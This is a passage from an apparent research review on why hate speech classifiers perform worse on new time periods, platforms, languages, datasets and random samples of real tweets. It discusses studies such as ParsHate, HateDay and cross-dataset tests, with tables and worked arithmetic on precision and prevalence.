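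Some of the missed tweets have doubtful labels. One calls a contestant a horrible person and hopes she and her partner are eliminated. Annotators labelled it sexist, although nothing in the text refers to gender, and Jin and colleagues think the annotators relied on what they knew about the show. Splitting by date may also have separated the few people who wrote most of the hateful tweets, which would lower the score for a reason unrelated to time.

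Deleting topic words did not improve the classifier's performance on new tweets. When Jin and colleagues removed names, hashtags and other topical words, the gap between the scores on the random and time-ordered splits shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7. It shrank only because the score fell more on the random split (5.9 points) than on the time-ordered split (2.6 points).

### Ten years of Persian tweets

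In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) labelled 1,000 Persian tweets from each year from 2013 to 2022. They chose half of each year's tweets at random and the other half to cover the full range of scores from an existing hate classifier. They tested a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on an older dataset covering 2020 to early 2023, another fine-tuned on all ten years of their own data, and GPT-5 with instructions but no labelled examples. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the years.

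| Test year | Llama 3, trained on 2020–2023 | Llama 3, trained on all ten years | GPT-5, no labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 57.9 | 64.0 | 59.9 |
| 2015 | 65.2 | 77.3 | 50.6 |
| 2018 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 70.6 |
| 2020 | 81.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| 2022 | 88.4 | 90.3 | 90.6 |

The Llama model trained on recent tweets scored about 30 points lower on tweets from 2013 than on those from 2022. The Llama model trained on all ten years dropped by 26 points and GPT-5 by 31, so the early tweets were harder for other reasons too. Their vocabulary is more varied, and fewer of the tweets are hateful. Comparing the two Llama models gives a better estimate of the effect of missing early data. Training on all ten years added 6 to 12 points for 2013 to 2015 but gave no consistent advantage for 2020 to 2022.

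Bokaei and colleagues also trained separate models on single years, which averaged 63.5, compared with 79.0 for the model trained on all ten years. They suggest that the variety of periods made that model more robust. But it also had ten times as many training tweets. Without a model trained on 1,000 tweets spread over the decade, the results can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of dataset size.

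Varied training data sometimes helps even when none of it is recent. *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) tested models on tweets from two awareness days in 2022, one about women and one about homophobia and transphobia. Four pretrained models scored 10 to 25 points higher after training on a mix of existing datasets than on the best single dataset, even with the mix cut to the size of that dataset. A mix is more likely to cover both subjects, so the choice of targets probably explains some of the gain.

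### New words and new meanings

Newer language models also seem to be less accurate on later posts, though changes in how common hate is among the posts explain much of the decline. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from Singapore without training them on any of the posts. GPT-4o's F1 for hate fell from 76 on posts from 2017 to 60 on posts from 2022, and most other models' scores also fell.

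One small model in the test never flagged anything, so its F1 for harmless posts depends only on their share of the data, h, and equals 2h / (1 + h). Its scores imply that about half the posts were hateful in 2017 but only 29% in 2022. If those shares are right, GPT-4o caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 36%. Lower prevalence alone would have reduced its F1 for hateful posts to about 63, so changes in language or topic could account for only about 3 points of the drop.

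Their other experiment tested new words directly, using 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair changed only one word, replacing an older expression with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models changed their answer in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Replacing a word with an ordinary synonym might also change some answers, so these figures are best read as upper limits on the effect of novelty.

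When a new word is missing from the training data, adding examples of it can fix the problem. An old word with a new meaning is harder to handle. "Gammon" is a kind of ham, but it has also become a political insult in Britain, so a classifier trained on older posts has learned from misleading examples. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on such older associations.

When a word gains a new meaning, the old one often survives. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, compiled a list of 19 English words with both neutral and derogatory senses, including "snowflake" and "ratchet". They started with more than 21,000 candidates, but their filters removed very common words and words without a suitable dictionary entry, so 19 is a poor estimate of how many such words exist. They took their older examples from newspapers printed between 1770 and 1964, which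 rarely published insults, so some senses that look new may have been in use earlier but not in print.

People sometimes give ordinary words a hateful meaning to avoid moderation. Yin and Zubiaga mention "Skype", "Google" and "banana" as code words for groups. Adding "Google" to a list of slurs would produce many false alarms, so a classifier needs examples of both uses and enough surrounding text to tell them apart.

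### New platforms

People on different platforms discuss different things, even when they are polite. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and does not need labels. In eleven of the topics, the most typical words concerned Wikipedia itself, such as "page", "edit", "article" and "copyright". These topics covered 54% of all comments and 58% of the harmless ones, but only 18% of the toxic ones.

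A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments can learn that talk about editing is harmless, but this doesn't help it classify tweets. When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT only on comments about Wikipedia-specific topics, it flagged far more harmless tweets, apparently because it classified anything unlike editing talk as toxic.

They then trained BERT on the full dataset, on a version without the harmless comments about Wikipedia, and on a version without any comments about Wikipedia. The table gives the share of tweets that each trained model classified correctly, counting any hateful or abusive tweet as toxic.

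| Test tweets | All comments | Without harmless Wikipedia topics | Without all Wikipedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy) | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy) | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Harmless (Founta) | 96% | 97% | 97% |

Removing roughly 84,000 harmless comments improved every result on tweets by 1 to 5 points. Macro-F1 on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.89, so testing only on those would have shown no benefit. The change in the ratio of toxic to harmless comments can't explain the improvement, because when Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko changed only that ratio, by removing harmless comments at random, the classifier caught more abuse but also flagged more harmless tweets.

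They also tested size on its own and found that going from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, with equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones, left the average results unchanged. This is some of the clearest evidence that adding comments from the same source can fail to improve a classifier's results on comments from elsewhere, although 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, is already a fairly large training set.

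Wikipedia's topics account for only a small part of the failures. Even the best version of the classifier missed 70% of sexist tweets and 60% of racist ones, while the original version recognised 94% of abusive tweets. The classifier moved from Wikipedia to Twitter in both cases, so the change of platform can't be the main reason for the difference. The Wikipedia annotators looked for comments likely to drive someone out of a discussion, a definition much closer to Founta and colleagues' "abusive" than to Waseem and Hovy's "sexist". The classifier caught every sexist tweet in the topic made up of swear words and insults, so the sexism it missed was mostly expressed in other ways.

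### New languages

Developers who have no labelled posts in a language can try cross-lingual transfer. They take a model pretrained on text in many languages, fine-tune it on labelled posts in one of them, often English, and use it to classify posts in another. This can work because pretraining tends to produce similar representations for sentences with similar meanings, even in different languages. Researchers call this zero-shot when it uses no labelled posts in the new language, but unlike zero-shot prompting, it still needs labelled posts in another language.

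Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested transfer between English, Spanish and Italian, separately for hate against women and hate against immigrants. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022) reproduces the results and counts a transfer as failed if macro-F1 is more than 25% below that of a model trained in the test language. By that measure, four of the six transfers failed for hate against women. Nozza kept the target group the same in training and testing, so a change of target can't have caused these failures.

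Swearing is a likely cause of errors when a classifier trained on one language is used on another. One of Nozza's examples is an Italian complaint about a broken washing machine. It ends with an interjection that literally contains an insult for a woman but here means something like "damn it". A model that has learned from another language to associate such insults with misogyny can easily flag the complaint as misogynistic.

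The results for immigrants are harder to interpret because a model trained and tested on English scored only 36.8. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* attributes this to search words and hashtags that the model had learned as shortcuts, and to a large difference between the training and test tweets. These faults in the English data make the baseline so low that a model transferred into English from another language can hardly look bad by comparison.

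Nozza concluded that zero-shot cross-lingual models cannot be used as they are. Röttger and colleagues found that a small number of local labels helps a lot. With 20 labelled posts in the test language, a multilingual model that had first been trained on English beat models pretrained for each language by 16 to 23 points in Spanish, Portuguese and Italian, but by only 4 or 5 in Arabic and Hindi. With 2,000 posts, the advantage disappeared in all five. English data is therefore a useful substitute for the first local labels, at least in some languages, but adds little once a developer has a couple of thousand.

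English may not be the best language to transfer from. *When Does Hate Transfer?* cites research that found better transfer into Persian from Arabic and Indonesian than from English. It also cites a comparison of English, Chinese and Korean in which a few local examples partly corrected errors caused by cultural differences.

### Countries that share a language

An Italian interjection looks different from its English translation, so a classifier with enough Italian examples can learn a separate rule for it. But countries that share a language often share spellings. For example, the abbreviation for "Pakistani" is spelled the same in Pakistan, where it is neutral, and in Britain, where it is a slur.

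A classifier that sees only the text has to learn an average. For a word w used in several countries c,

p(hate | w) = Σ_c p(c | w) × p(hate | w, c)

In an invented example, a word is hateful in 90% of its British uses and 5% of its Pakistani ones. If 95% of the training examples containing the word come from Britain, it is hateful in about 86% of them (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05), and the classifier will tend to flag harmless posts from Pakistan. Collecting equal numbers from both countries lowers that share to about 48%, which matches neither country's rate. Labelling more posts in the same proportions only makes the estimate of the combined share more precise.

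When a word's meaning differs between countries, varied training data helps if the rest of the post reveals the country, because the classifier can learn the word's meaning in each context. Otherwise the classifier needs the user's location or community, which researchers often don't have. Without that information, it learns an average of the word's uses across the training data. Most of the English-language users whom Tonneau and colleagues could locate were in the United States and the United Kingdom, so that average will usually be closer to how people use the word there.

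Low scores on posts from one country don't show which of these problems caused them. On the Singaporean Reddit posts, OpenAI's moderation service had an F1 for hate between 2 and 13 in every year, and Perspective's was between 35 and 51. Unfamiliar slang or local groups could be the cause, but Di Bonaventura and colleagues had no matching posts from another country to compare. The dataset is also called Singapore Online Attacks, so its labels may cover more than hate speech.

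People in different countries may also disagree about whether a post is hateful even when they understand it the same way. *When Does Hate Transfer?* cites Multi3Hate, a dataset that combines text and images, as evidence that what people perceive as hate differs greatly between cultures. Collecting more text from each country would not settle which judgement a classifier should follow.

Local datasets can also differ in whom they count as a target. In ParsHate, a Persian dataset, 76% of the hateful tweets target political groups and figures, and 2% target gender. Many definitions of hate speech leave out political affiliation, so a classifier trained on data labelled under one of them would miss much of what the ParsHate annotators labelled as hateful, even if it processed Persian perfectly.

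Recognising some hate also requires local knowledge. Three native speakers labelled every tweet in ParsHate and marked 7% of the hateful ones as implicit. Nearly half of these relied on a cultural or historical reference. The annotators agreed least on this type, mainly because they did not all recognise the same references. Even after training on all ten years, the Llama model had an F1 of about 84 on explicit hate but only 4 on implicit hate. The shortage of implicit examples, only about 200 in the whole dataset, is a plausible cause, but if a tweet insults someone by comparing them to a historical figure, adding a thousand tweets about other figures may not help much.

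## What happens when a classifier is tested on another dataset

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one labelled dataset and test it on another. This needs no new labels, and it is harder than testing on a random split of the same dataset because most of the shortcuts in the first dataset don't work on the second. But it changes many things at once, since two datasets usually differ in topics, targets and time period, and their annotators rarely followed the same instructions.

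In *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) ran this test with BERT on four English Twitter datasets. Three were those of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues (in a larger release of about 100,000 tweets). The fourth was the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which has 14,100 tweets. They relabelled hateful, abusive and offensive tweets as abusive and all others as harmless. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

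| Training data | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the ordinary scores, where the training and test tweets come from the same dataset. Each row shows one classifier's scores on different test sets. Most losses relative to the diagonal score in the same row are between 2 and 35 points. But test sets differ in difficulty, and the classifier trained on OLID scored 14 points higher on Founta and colleagues' tweets than on OLID's.

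Reading down a column is usually more informative because the test tweets stay the same, so the scores show how much worse a classifier does than one trained on the dataset those tweets come from. The smallest loss is again about 2 points, on Founta and colleagues' tweets. The largest is 41 points, for the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data and tested on Davidson and colleagues'. Its score of 53.0 is not much better than the 45 that a program would get by flagging every tweet.

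### Losses of more than 30 points

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues found larger losses with older models. They rebuilt published classifiers, including logistic regression and recurrent networks, and tested them on four datasets: Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, Waseem and Hovy's tweets, Davidson and colleagues' tweets, and 2,435 tweets about refugees and Muslims. In 16 of 18 cross-dataset tests, macro-F1 was more than 30 points lower than on the classifier's own test set. A network trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 83 on its own test set and 14 on the Wikipedia comments.

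To score only 14, the network must have flagged most of the harmless comments. About 12% of the Wikipedia comments are attacks, so a program that flags nothing would score about 47, and one that flags everything would score about 11. Wikipedia comments are about four times as long as tweets on average, which may have caused errors in a model trained only on tweets. In 12 of the 18 tests, the classifier did no better than a program that flags nothing.

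One classifier did well on another dataset because its small training set had left it with a limited vocabulary. Gröndahl and colleagues ran five of the classifiers on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues' annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful. The classifier trained on the 2,435 tweets about refugees and Muslims correctly classified 89% of them as not hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for the others. On average, more than 40% of the words in each test tweet were missing from that classifier's vocabulary, and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless tweets.

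Gröndahl and colleagues also retrained four types of model on each dataset. When the training and test posts came from the same dataset, the scores of the best and worst types differed by at most 7 points. They concluded that the type of data and the labelling criteria matter more than the design of the model. But their experiment can't separate the effects of these two factors, because both changed whenever the dataset did.

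### Different definitions

Conflicting definitions of hate speech may account for some of these losses. *DEFVERIFY* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) reports that HateXplain counts men as possible targets of hate speech. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset, a collection of 41,255 posts that people wrote for training classifiers, explicitly excludes them. A classifier that had learned HateXplain's definition perfectly would flag an invented post such as "Men are filthy animals and no school should hire one," but would be marked wrong under the other dataset's definition.

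Differences in which tweets count as positive can greatly lower a classifier's scores. Davidson and colleagues' dataset has 1,430 hateful tweets, 19,190 offensive ones and 4,163 that are neither. Suppose a classifier perfectly separates the hateful and offensive tweets from the rest. If researchers then count only the hateful tweets as positive, the same classifier's precision on the same tweets is 1,430 / 20,620, or 7%, and its macro-F1 falls from 100 to 22.

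The choice of labels probably explains some of the difference between the two studies above. Both took classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's data and tested them on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. Swamy and colleagues counted offensive tweets as abusive and got a macro-F1 of 53, while Gröndahl and colleagues counted them as harmless and got 28 and 33 with two networks. Swamy and colleagues also used BERT, a stronger model, which may explain part of the gap.

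Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, tried to vary the definition more directly. They had crowd workers relabel posts from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia under five definitions, including "toxic", "offensive" and "hate speech", and tested BERT models trained on the original labels. Accuracy on the new labels ranged from 23 points lower to 21 points higher than on the original ones.

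These changes do not measure the effect of definitions alone. One model trained on Davidson and colleagues' hate labels was 82% accurate on posts from the same dataset with their original labels, but only 64% accurate on posts from that dataset that new annotators had labelled using Davidson and colleagues' definition of hate speech. Since the definition was the same, much of the drop probably came from the new annotators. Each accuracy figure is also based on at most 250 posts.

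### Do classifiers learn their dataset's definition?

Differing definitions can fully explain a loss only if the classifier has learned the definition behind its training data. Khurana and colleagues checked this for six English datasets:

1. They broke each definition down into parts, such as which groups count as targets, whether dominant groups are included, and whether stereotypes or calls for violence count as hate.
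2. They marked which parts applied to each HateCheck case, and added cases about men and white people as well as offensive cases that attacked no group.
3. They fine-tuned two BERT-type models on each dataset and compared the models' answers with what the definition required.
4. Where the answers didn't match, they searched the training posts for a possible cause.

Most of the models failed on some cases that their dataset's definition explicitly covered. The definition for one dataset of 39,565 social media comments includes men as targets, but models trained on that dataset did not recognise hate against men. Of the 528 training comments that mentioned men, annotators had labelled only 120 as hateful, and they had labelled similar insults inconsistently.

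Models trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset made the opposite mistake and flagged attacks on white people as hate speech, even though the dataset's definition excludes white people as targets. Of the 1,140 training posts containing "white", 746 were labelled hateful, many of them because they expressed white superiority. The models had probably learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate speech.

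Waseem and Hovy's criteria cover racism, but Khurana and colleagues found the word "black" in only 64 of the dataset's posts, 11 of them labelled racist. Models trained on this dataset did badly on racism because it had too few examples, despite the broad criteria.

They also tested each model on the hateful posts from the other datasets. Models did not generally do better on datasets that defined hate speech similarly to their training data. The ones trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset transferred best, recognising 90% of the hateful posts in Davidson and colleagues' dataset and 95% of those in HateXplain. But this test included only hateful posts, so a model could do well by flagging too many posts. More than half of the Dynamically Generated posts are hateful, which may have encouraged models trained on them to do so.

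These results weaken the explanation based on definitions but don't rule it out, because annotators of different datasets can apply similar definitions differently. A classifier learns from the labels, and the written definition is only a rough guide to those.

### Measuring how similar two datasets are

Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the labelled posts instead of the definitions. They represented each word as a vector, averaged the vectors for each post, and then averaged the posts in each class. The cosine distance between two classes with average vectors a and b is

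d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Yin and Zubiaga note that Davidson and colleagues' hate class is very different from Waseem and Hovy's racist and sexist classes, but relatively close to the hate class in HatEval and the "identity hate" class in the Kaggle Wikipedia comments. The difference fits the poor transfer between Davidson and colleagues' data and Waseem and Hovy's.

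Fortuna and colleagues conclude that most public datasets are incompatible because their creators define equivalent concepts in many different ways. The distances alone don't prove that definitions are the cause, since differences in topic can also produce them. Sexist tweets about a cooking show would be far from racist tweets full of slurs even if the same annotators had labelled both by the same rules. The distances can still help a developer predict poor transfer.

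Labels can also be inconsistent within one dataset. Insults and obscenity are supposed to be subtypes of toxicity in the Wikipedia data, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labelled insulting and 317 labelled obscene that were not labelled toxic.

### Which datasets transfer best

Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts produce classifiers that transfer better. Wiegand and colleagues instead attributed better transfer to explicit abuse and less biased sampling. The two datasets that transferred best in their comparison, the Wikipedia comments and Founta and colleagues' Twitter dataset, were among those with the smallest shares of abuse.

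Swamy and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, where 83% of the tweets are hateful or offensive. Training on it gave the best transfer to Waseem and Hovy's tweets. But it did no better than training on OLID when the test was Founta and colleagues' tweets, and worse than training on Founta and colleagues' data when the test was OLID. In the other three datasets, between 26% and 33% of the tweets are abusive. That difference is too small to explain why the classifier trained on OLID beat the one trained on Waseem and Hovy's data by 33 points on Founta and colleagues' tweets.

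Both studies' results are more consistent with a difference in how explicit the abuse is. Nearly all of Davidson and colleagues' tweets contain a slur or swear word, while fewer than half of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset contain an abusive term. A BERT model that Swamy and colleagues trained on OLID flagged 97% of the tweets labelled abusive in Founta and colleagues' dataset and 78% of those labelled hateful, but only 43% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's. OLID also contains few examples of sexism, which may explain part of that gap.

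The case for less biased sampling is weaker. Davidson and colleagues collected their data with a biased lexicon search, but classifiers trained on it transferred fairly well. Biased sampling may matter mainly when it ties the abuse to a narrow topic, as it did in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that Founta and colleagues' data and OLID transfer well to each other because they contain similar tweets. When they searched Founta and colleagues' 100,000 tweets for the terms used to collect OLID, they got only about 6,600 hits. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data did just as well on Founta and colleagues' tweets, so those tweets may simply be easy to classify.

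The share of abuse in the training data probably still matters, because Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that it affects how readily a classifier flags posts. Khurana and colleagues found that models trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset recognised significantly less hate in other datasets when the training data was made less balanced, but not when it was made smaller.

Balancing the test data can also make the drop in performance look smaller. Korre and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts throughout. With the original labels, their model trained on Davidson and colleagues' hate class was only 3 to 7 points less accurate on the other test sets than on its own.

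Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner published a follow-up study in 2021 on how well classifiers for hate speech and related categories transfer between datasets. According to Khurana and colleagues, the study found that transfer depended decisively on the choice of model and the category being detected, and that a classifier's score on its own dataset gave some indication of how well it would transfer. Classifiers for toxic and offensive language transferred more easily than those for hate speech, since toxic and offensive language often contains recognisable words.

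The finding about categories agrees with the evidence on explicit abuse. The finding about a classifier's score on its own test set does not fit Swamy and colleagues' results, where the classifier trained on OLID had the lowest such score but transferred well. Four datasets are too few to overturn the general pattern, but the OLID result is a reason for developers not to choose training data by that score alone.

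### Merging datasets

Merging datasets that are narrow in different ways should give a classifier more varied examples. Antypas and Camacho-Collados combined 13 datasets into one of 83,230 English tweets. They removed near-duplicates and reduced the labels to hate and not hate. They generally left out tweets that a dataset had put in a separate offensive class, including about 19,000 from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. This made the labels more consistent but also removed many of the tweets that are hardest to tell apart from hate.

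They trained each model on the full mix, on the best single dataset, and on a sample of the mix the same size as that dataset. The first three score columns give the average macro-F1 over 12 test sets. The last column shows the gain from the same-size mix when one test set, discussed below, is left out.

| Model | Tweets in best single dataset | Best single dataset | Same-size mix | Full mix | Same-size gain without one test set |
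|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,291 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 | +7.5 |
| TimeLMs | 1,147 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa | 1,147 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 | −0.3 |
| BERT | 2,099 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 | +1.9 |

Training on the full mix of datasets raised the average score by about 10 to 12 points. With the amount of training data held equal, the gain was 3 to 10 points. Antypas and Camacho-Collados take this as evidence that diversity itself helps.

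But for three of the four models, most or all of the gain from same-size mixes came from a single test set, on prejudice against East Asians during the Covid pandemic. The best single-dataset classifiers scored 10 to 20 on it, and those trained on same-size mixes scored 49 to 54. Without that test set, only BERTweet gained much. Scores on that test set are also unreliable, because 746 of its 767 tweets are hateful and macro-F1 gives the 21 harmless tweets as much weight as all the hateful ones combined.

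A more basic problem is that the mix contained training tweets from every dataset used for testing. A classifier trained on a single dataset was tested on eleven unfamiliar datasets, while one trained on the mix had training examples from all twelve. The experiment therefore shows that a mix covers its own sources better than any one of them does, but it is weaker evidence of how the classifier would do on a new source.

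Merging datasets can also create a new shortcut. In the collection, 97% of the tweets from the dataset on East Asian prejudice are hateful, compared with 8% of those from OLID. A classifier could learn to recognise which dataset a tweet came from and guess the label from that. This would improve its scores on held-out tweets from the same datasets, but would be useless or harmful on tweets from other sources.

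The results were different on the one test set from outside the collection, which consists of tweets from two awareness days in 2022. Training on the same-size mixes gave scores 7 to 22 points higher than training on the full mix, although the full mix had at least eleven times as many tweets. Balance is a likely reason, because the same-size mixes contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets and the full mix did not. However, the test set has only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, and one person labelled them all.

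The results for single datasets are further evidence that size matters less than content. For two of the models, the best single training set had 1,147 tweets, although several of the other sets had around 10,000.

Larger collections such as MetaHate (2024), which merges dozens of older datasets, have more examples and cover more topics. But they don't remove conflicts between labelling rules, and they can contain the same shortcut if the share of hate varies between sources. A better test of merging is to train on all the datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. To find out what variety contributes, researchers would also need to compare mixes of the same size and with the same share of hate.

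### Keeping the definitions separate

Multi-task training lets a model learn from several datasets without treating their labels as interchangeable. The datasets share most of the model, which turns a post x into a vector h(x), but each dataset k has its own output:

p_k(hate | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_k · h(x) + b_k))

Here w_k and b_k are weights learned only from dataset k's labels. Developers train the whole model to minimize the sum of its errors on all the datasets. The invented post about men could then score high on the HateXplain output and low on the Dynamically Generated dataset's output, while both outputs benefit from what the shared part has learned about insults. Plain merging would instead train a single output on conflicting labels for the same post.

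Swamy and colleagues describe a multi-task model by Waseem, Thorne and Bingel (2018) that improved on training with a single dataset and was competitive with the best single-dataset models. It could also make predictions for more than one dataset. Yuan and Rizoiu (2025), in *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning*, use multi-task learning in a case study of political public figures.

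Separate outputs deal with conflicting definitions, but they don't add topics or targets missing from the training data. When posts come from a new source, none of the outputs has been trained for it. A developer can use the output whose labelling rules are closest to the platform's policy, or label some of the new posts and train another output on them.

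## How classifiers perform on random samples of real posts

Cross-dataset tests show how a classifier handles posts unlike those it was trained on, but most of the test sets contain a far higher proportion of hateful posts than a large platform does. On a platform, harmless posts can outnumber hateful ones by more than a hundred to one, so a classifier that does well on a labelled dataset may flag mostly harmless posts.

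### How rarity lowers precision

Let π be the prevalence of hate, r the classifier's recall, and f its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless posts it flags. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In the average dataset that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 36.7% of posts were abusive. Out of 10,000 posts from such a dataset, the classifier flags 2,936 of the 3,670 abusive ones and 317 of the 6,330 harmless ones. Its precision is 2,936 / 3,253, or about 90%.

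Now suppose that only 0.7% of posts are hateful. Out of 10,000 posts, the same classifier flags 56 of the 70 hateful ones and 497 of the 9,930 harmless ones. Its precision is 56 / 553, or about 10%.

To get back to 90% precision without catching less hate, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.06%, or one harmless post in 1,600. A test set with 1,000 harmless posts is too small to measure a rate that low.

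### One day of tweets

The 0.7% comes from HateDay, a study that also tested public classifiers on random samples of tweets. Tonneau and colleagues drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets each from all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Eight samples each cover one language, and the other four each cover a country where people tweet mostly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the tweet received the majority label.

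Hateful tweets ranged from 0.2% of the sample in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, 2.5 times as common in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, a figure that is high partly because nearly all tweets are neutral. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used larger samples from the same day and Twitter's own definition of hate. Agreement in that study was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance.

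HateDay tested Perspective, popular open-source classifiers for each language or country, and two small language models, all without further training. Across models and samples, average precision was 9.4% on the HateDay dataset, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on functional tests from HateCheck and its multilingual version. The table shows the best-performing model on the HateDay dataset for each language, which was Perspective for every language except German.

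| Language | Labelled posts in academic datasets | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 590,142 | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Arabic | 464,260 | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Turkish | 115,408 | 31.4% | 6.5% |
| German | 60,680 | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Portuguese | 43,222 | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Spanish | 34,811 | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| French | 18,071 | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| Indonesian | 14,306 | 65.5% | 11.1% |

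The best models for the four countries scored 42.9% in India, 30.9% in Nigeria, 12.3% in the United States and 9.1% in Kenya.

Tonneau and colleagues emphasise that average precision was higher for European languages (23.1%) than for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish (9.3%). But precision for English was no higher than for Arabic or Indonesian, so the gap comes mostly from French and Spanish. Turkish, which Perspective does not support, also lowers the second group's average.

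Some of the academic scores may be inflated because developers may have trained their classifiers on some of the test posts. Those posts were a random tenth of all the public datasets the team had collected. One open-source Indonesian classifier scored 90.2% on the academic data and 3.5% on HateDay.

### How much of the gap is rarity

Average precision falls as hate speech becomes rarer, even if the classifier is unchanged, so the three averages are not directly comparable. Random scoring would get an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hate speech, which is about 69% on HateCheck and about 0.7% on HateDay. The classifiers therefore scored 18 percentage points above chance on HateCheck and about 13 times chance on HateDay.

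The English results give a rough idea of how much the rarity of hateful posts alone can lower average precision. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, reports that 31% of the posts in English hate speech datasets are hateful, compared with 0.4% in HateDay's English sample. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, a classifier with an average precision of 59% at the higher prevalence would drop to about 2% at the lower one. Perspective's average precision on the HateDay sample was 10.1%.

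By this estimate, Perspective was better at separating hateful from harmless posts on random tweets than on academic datasets. That is plausible, because focused sampling collects many harmless posts that resemble hate, while most random tweets look nothing like it. The bell curves are a crude assumption, but the drop from 59% to 10% is clearly not good evidence that the classifier is worse at separating them on random tweets.

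In most HateDay samples, the 1% of tweets with the highest scores contained only 20% to 40% of the hate. This is a fairer measure of a classifier because it depends much less on how common hate is. No threshold gave any model both precision and recall above 50% in any sample, and the best F1 was 47, in India.

### Offensive posts and missed political hate

Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample and found that 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, United States and Kenya samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Other false alarms quoted someone else's hateful remark to question it, or were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the tweet they answered.

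The team treated hateful tweets that scored outside the top 1% as misses. Political hate was over-represented among them in ten of the twelve samples, and hate based on religion was under-represented in ten. Gender-based hate was over-represented in seven, which is weak evidence because chance alone would give about six. Tweets that only two of the three annotators had called hateful were also over-represented, so some of the misses were borderline cases.

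The classifiers' failure to detect some political hate seems to come from a gap in the training data, though differing definitions could produce the same pattern, as with the Persian tweets in ParsHate. Political hate was more common in HateDay than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the samples, and in German it made up 66% of all hate. But Tonneau and colleagues counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate, and many dataset creators don't.

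The 2026 follow-up allows a rough check on the effect of political tweets, because Twitter's policy did not protect political groups. Under that policy, the prevalence of hate speech in the eight languages fell to 0.29%. The best models' average precision across the twelve samples fell from about 20% to 14%, but rose from roughly 28 to roughly 50 times that of random scoring. This suggests that political tweets had lowered the scores, but it can't show whether the classifiers lacked examples of political hate or followed a different definition.

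### Matching targets or more data

HateDay compares two explanations for the differences between samples. For each language or country, Tonneau and colleagues calculated what share of the academic datasets covered each type of target, and what share of the hate in HateDay attacked it. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical, to measure how closely the two sets of shares matched.

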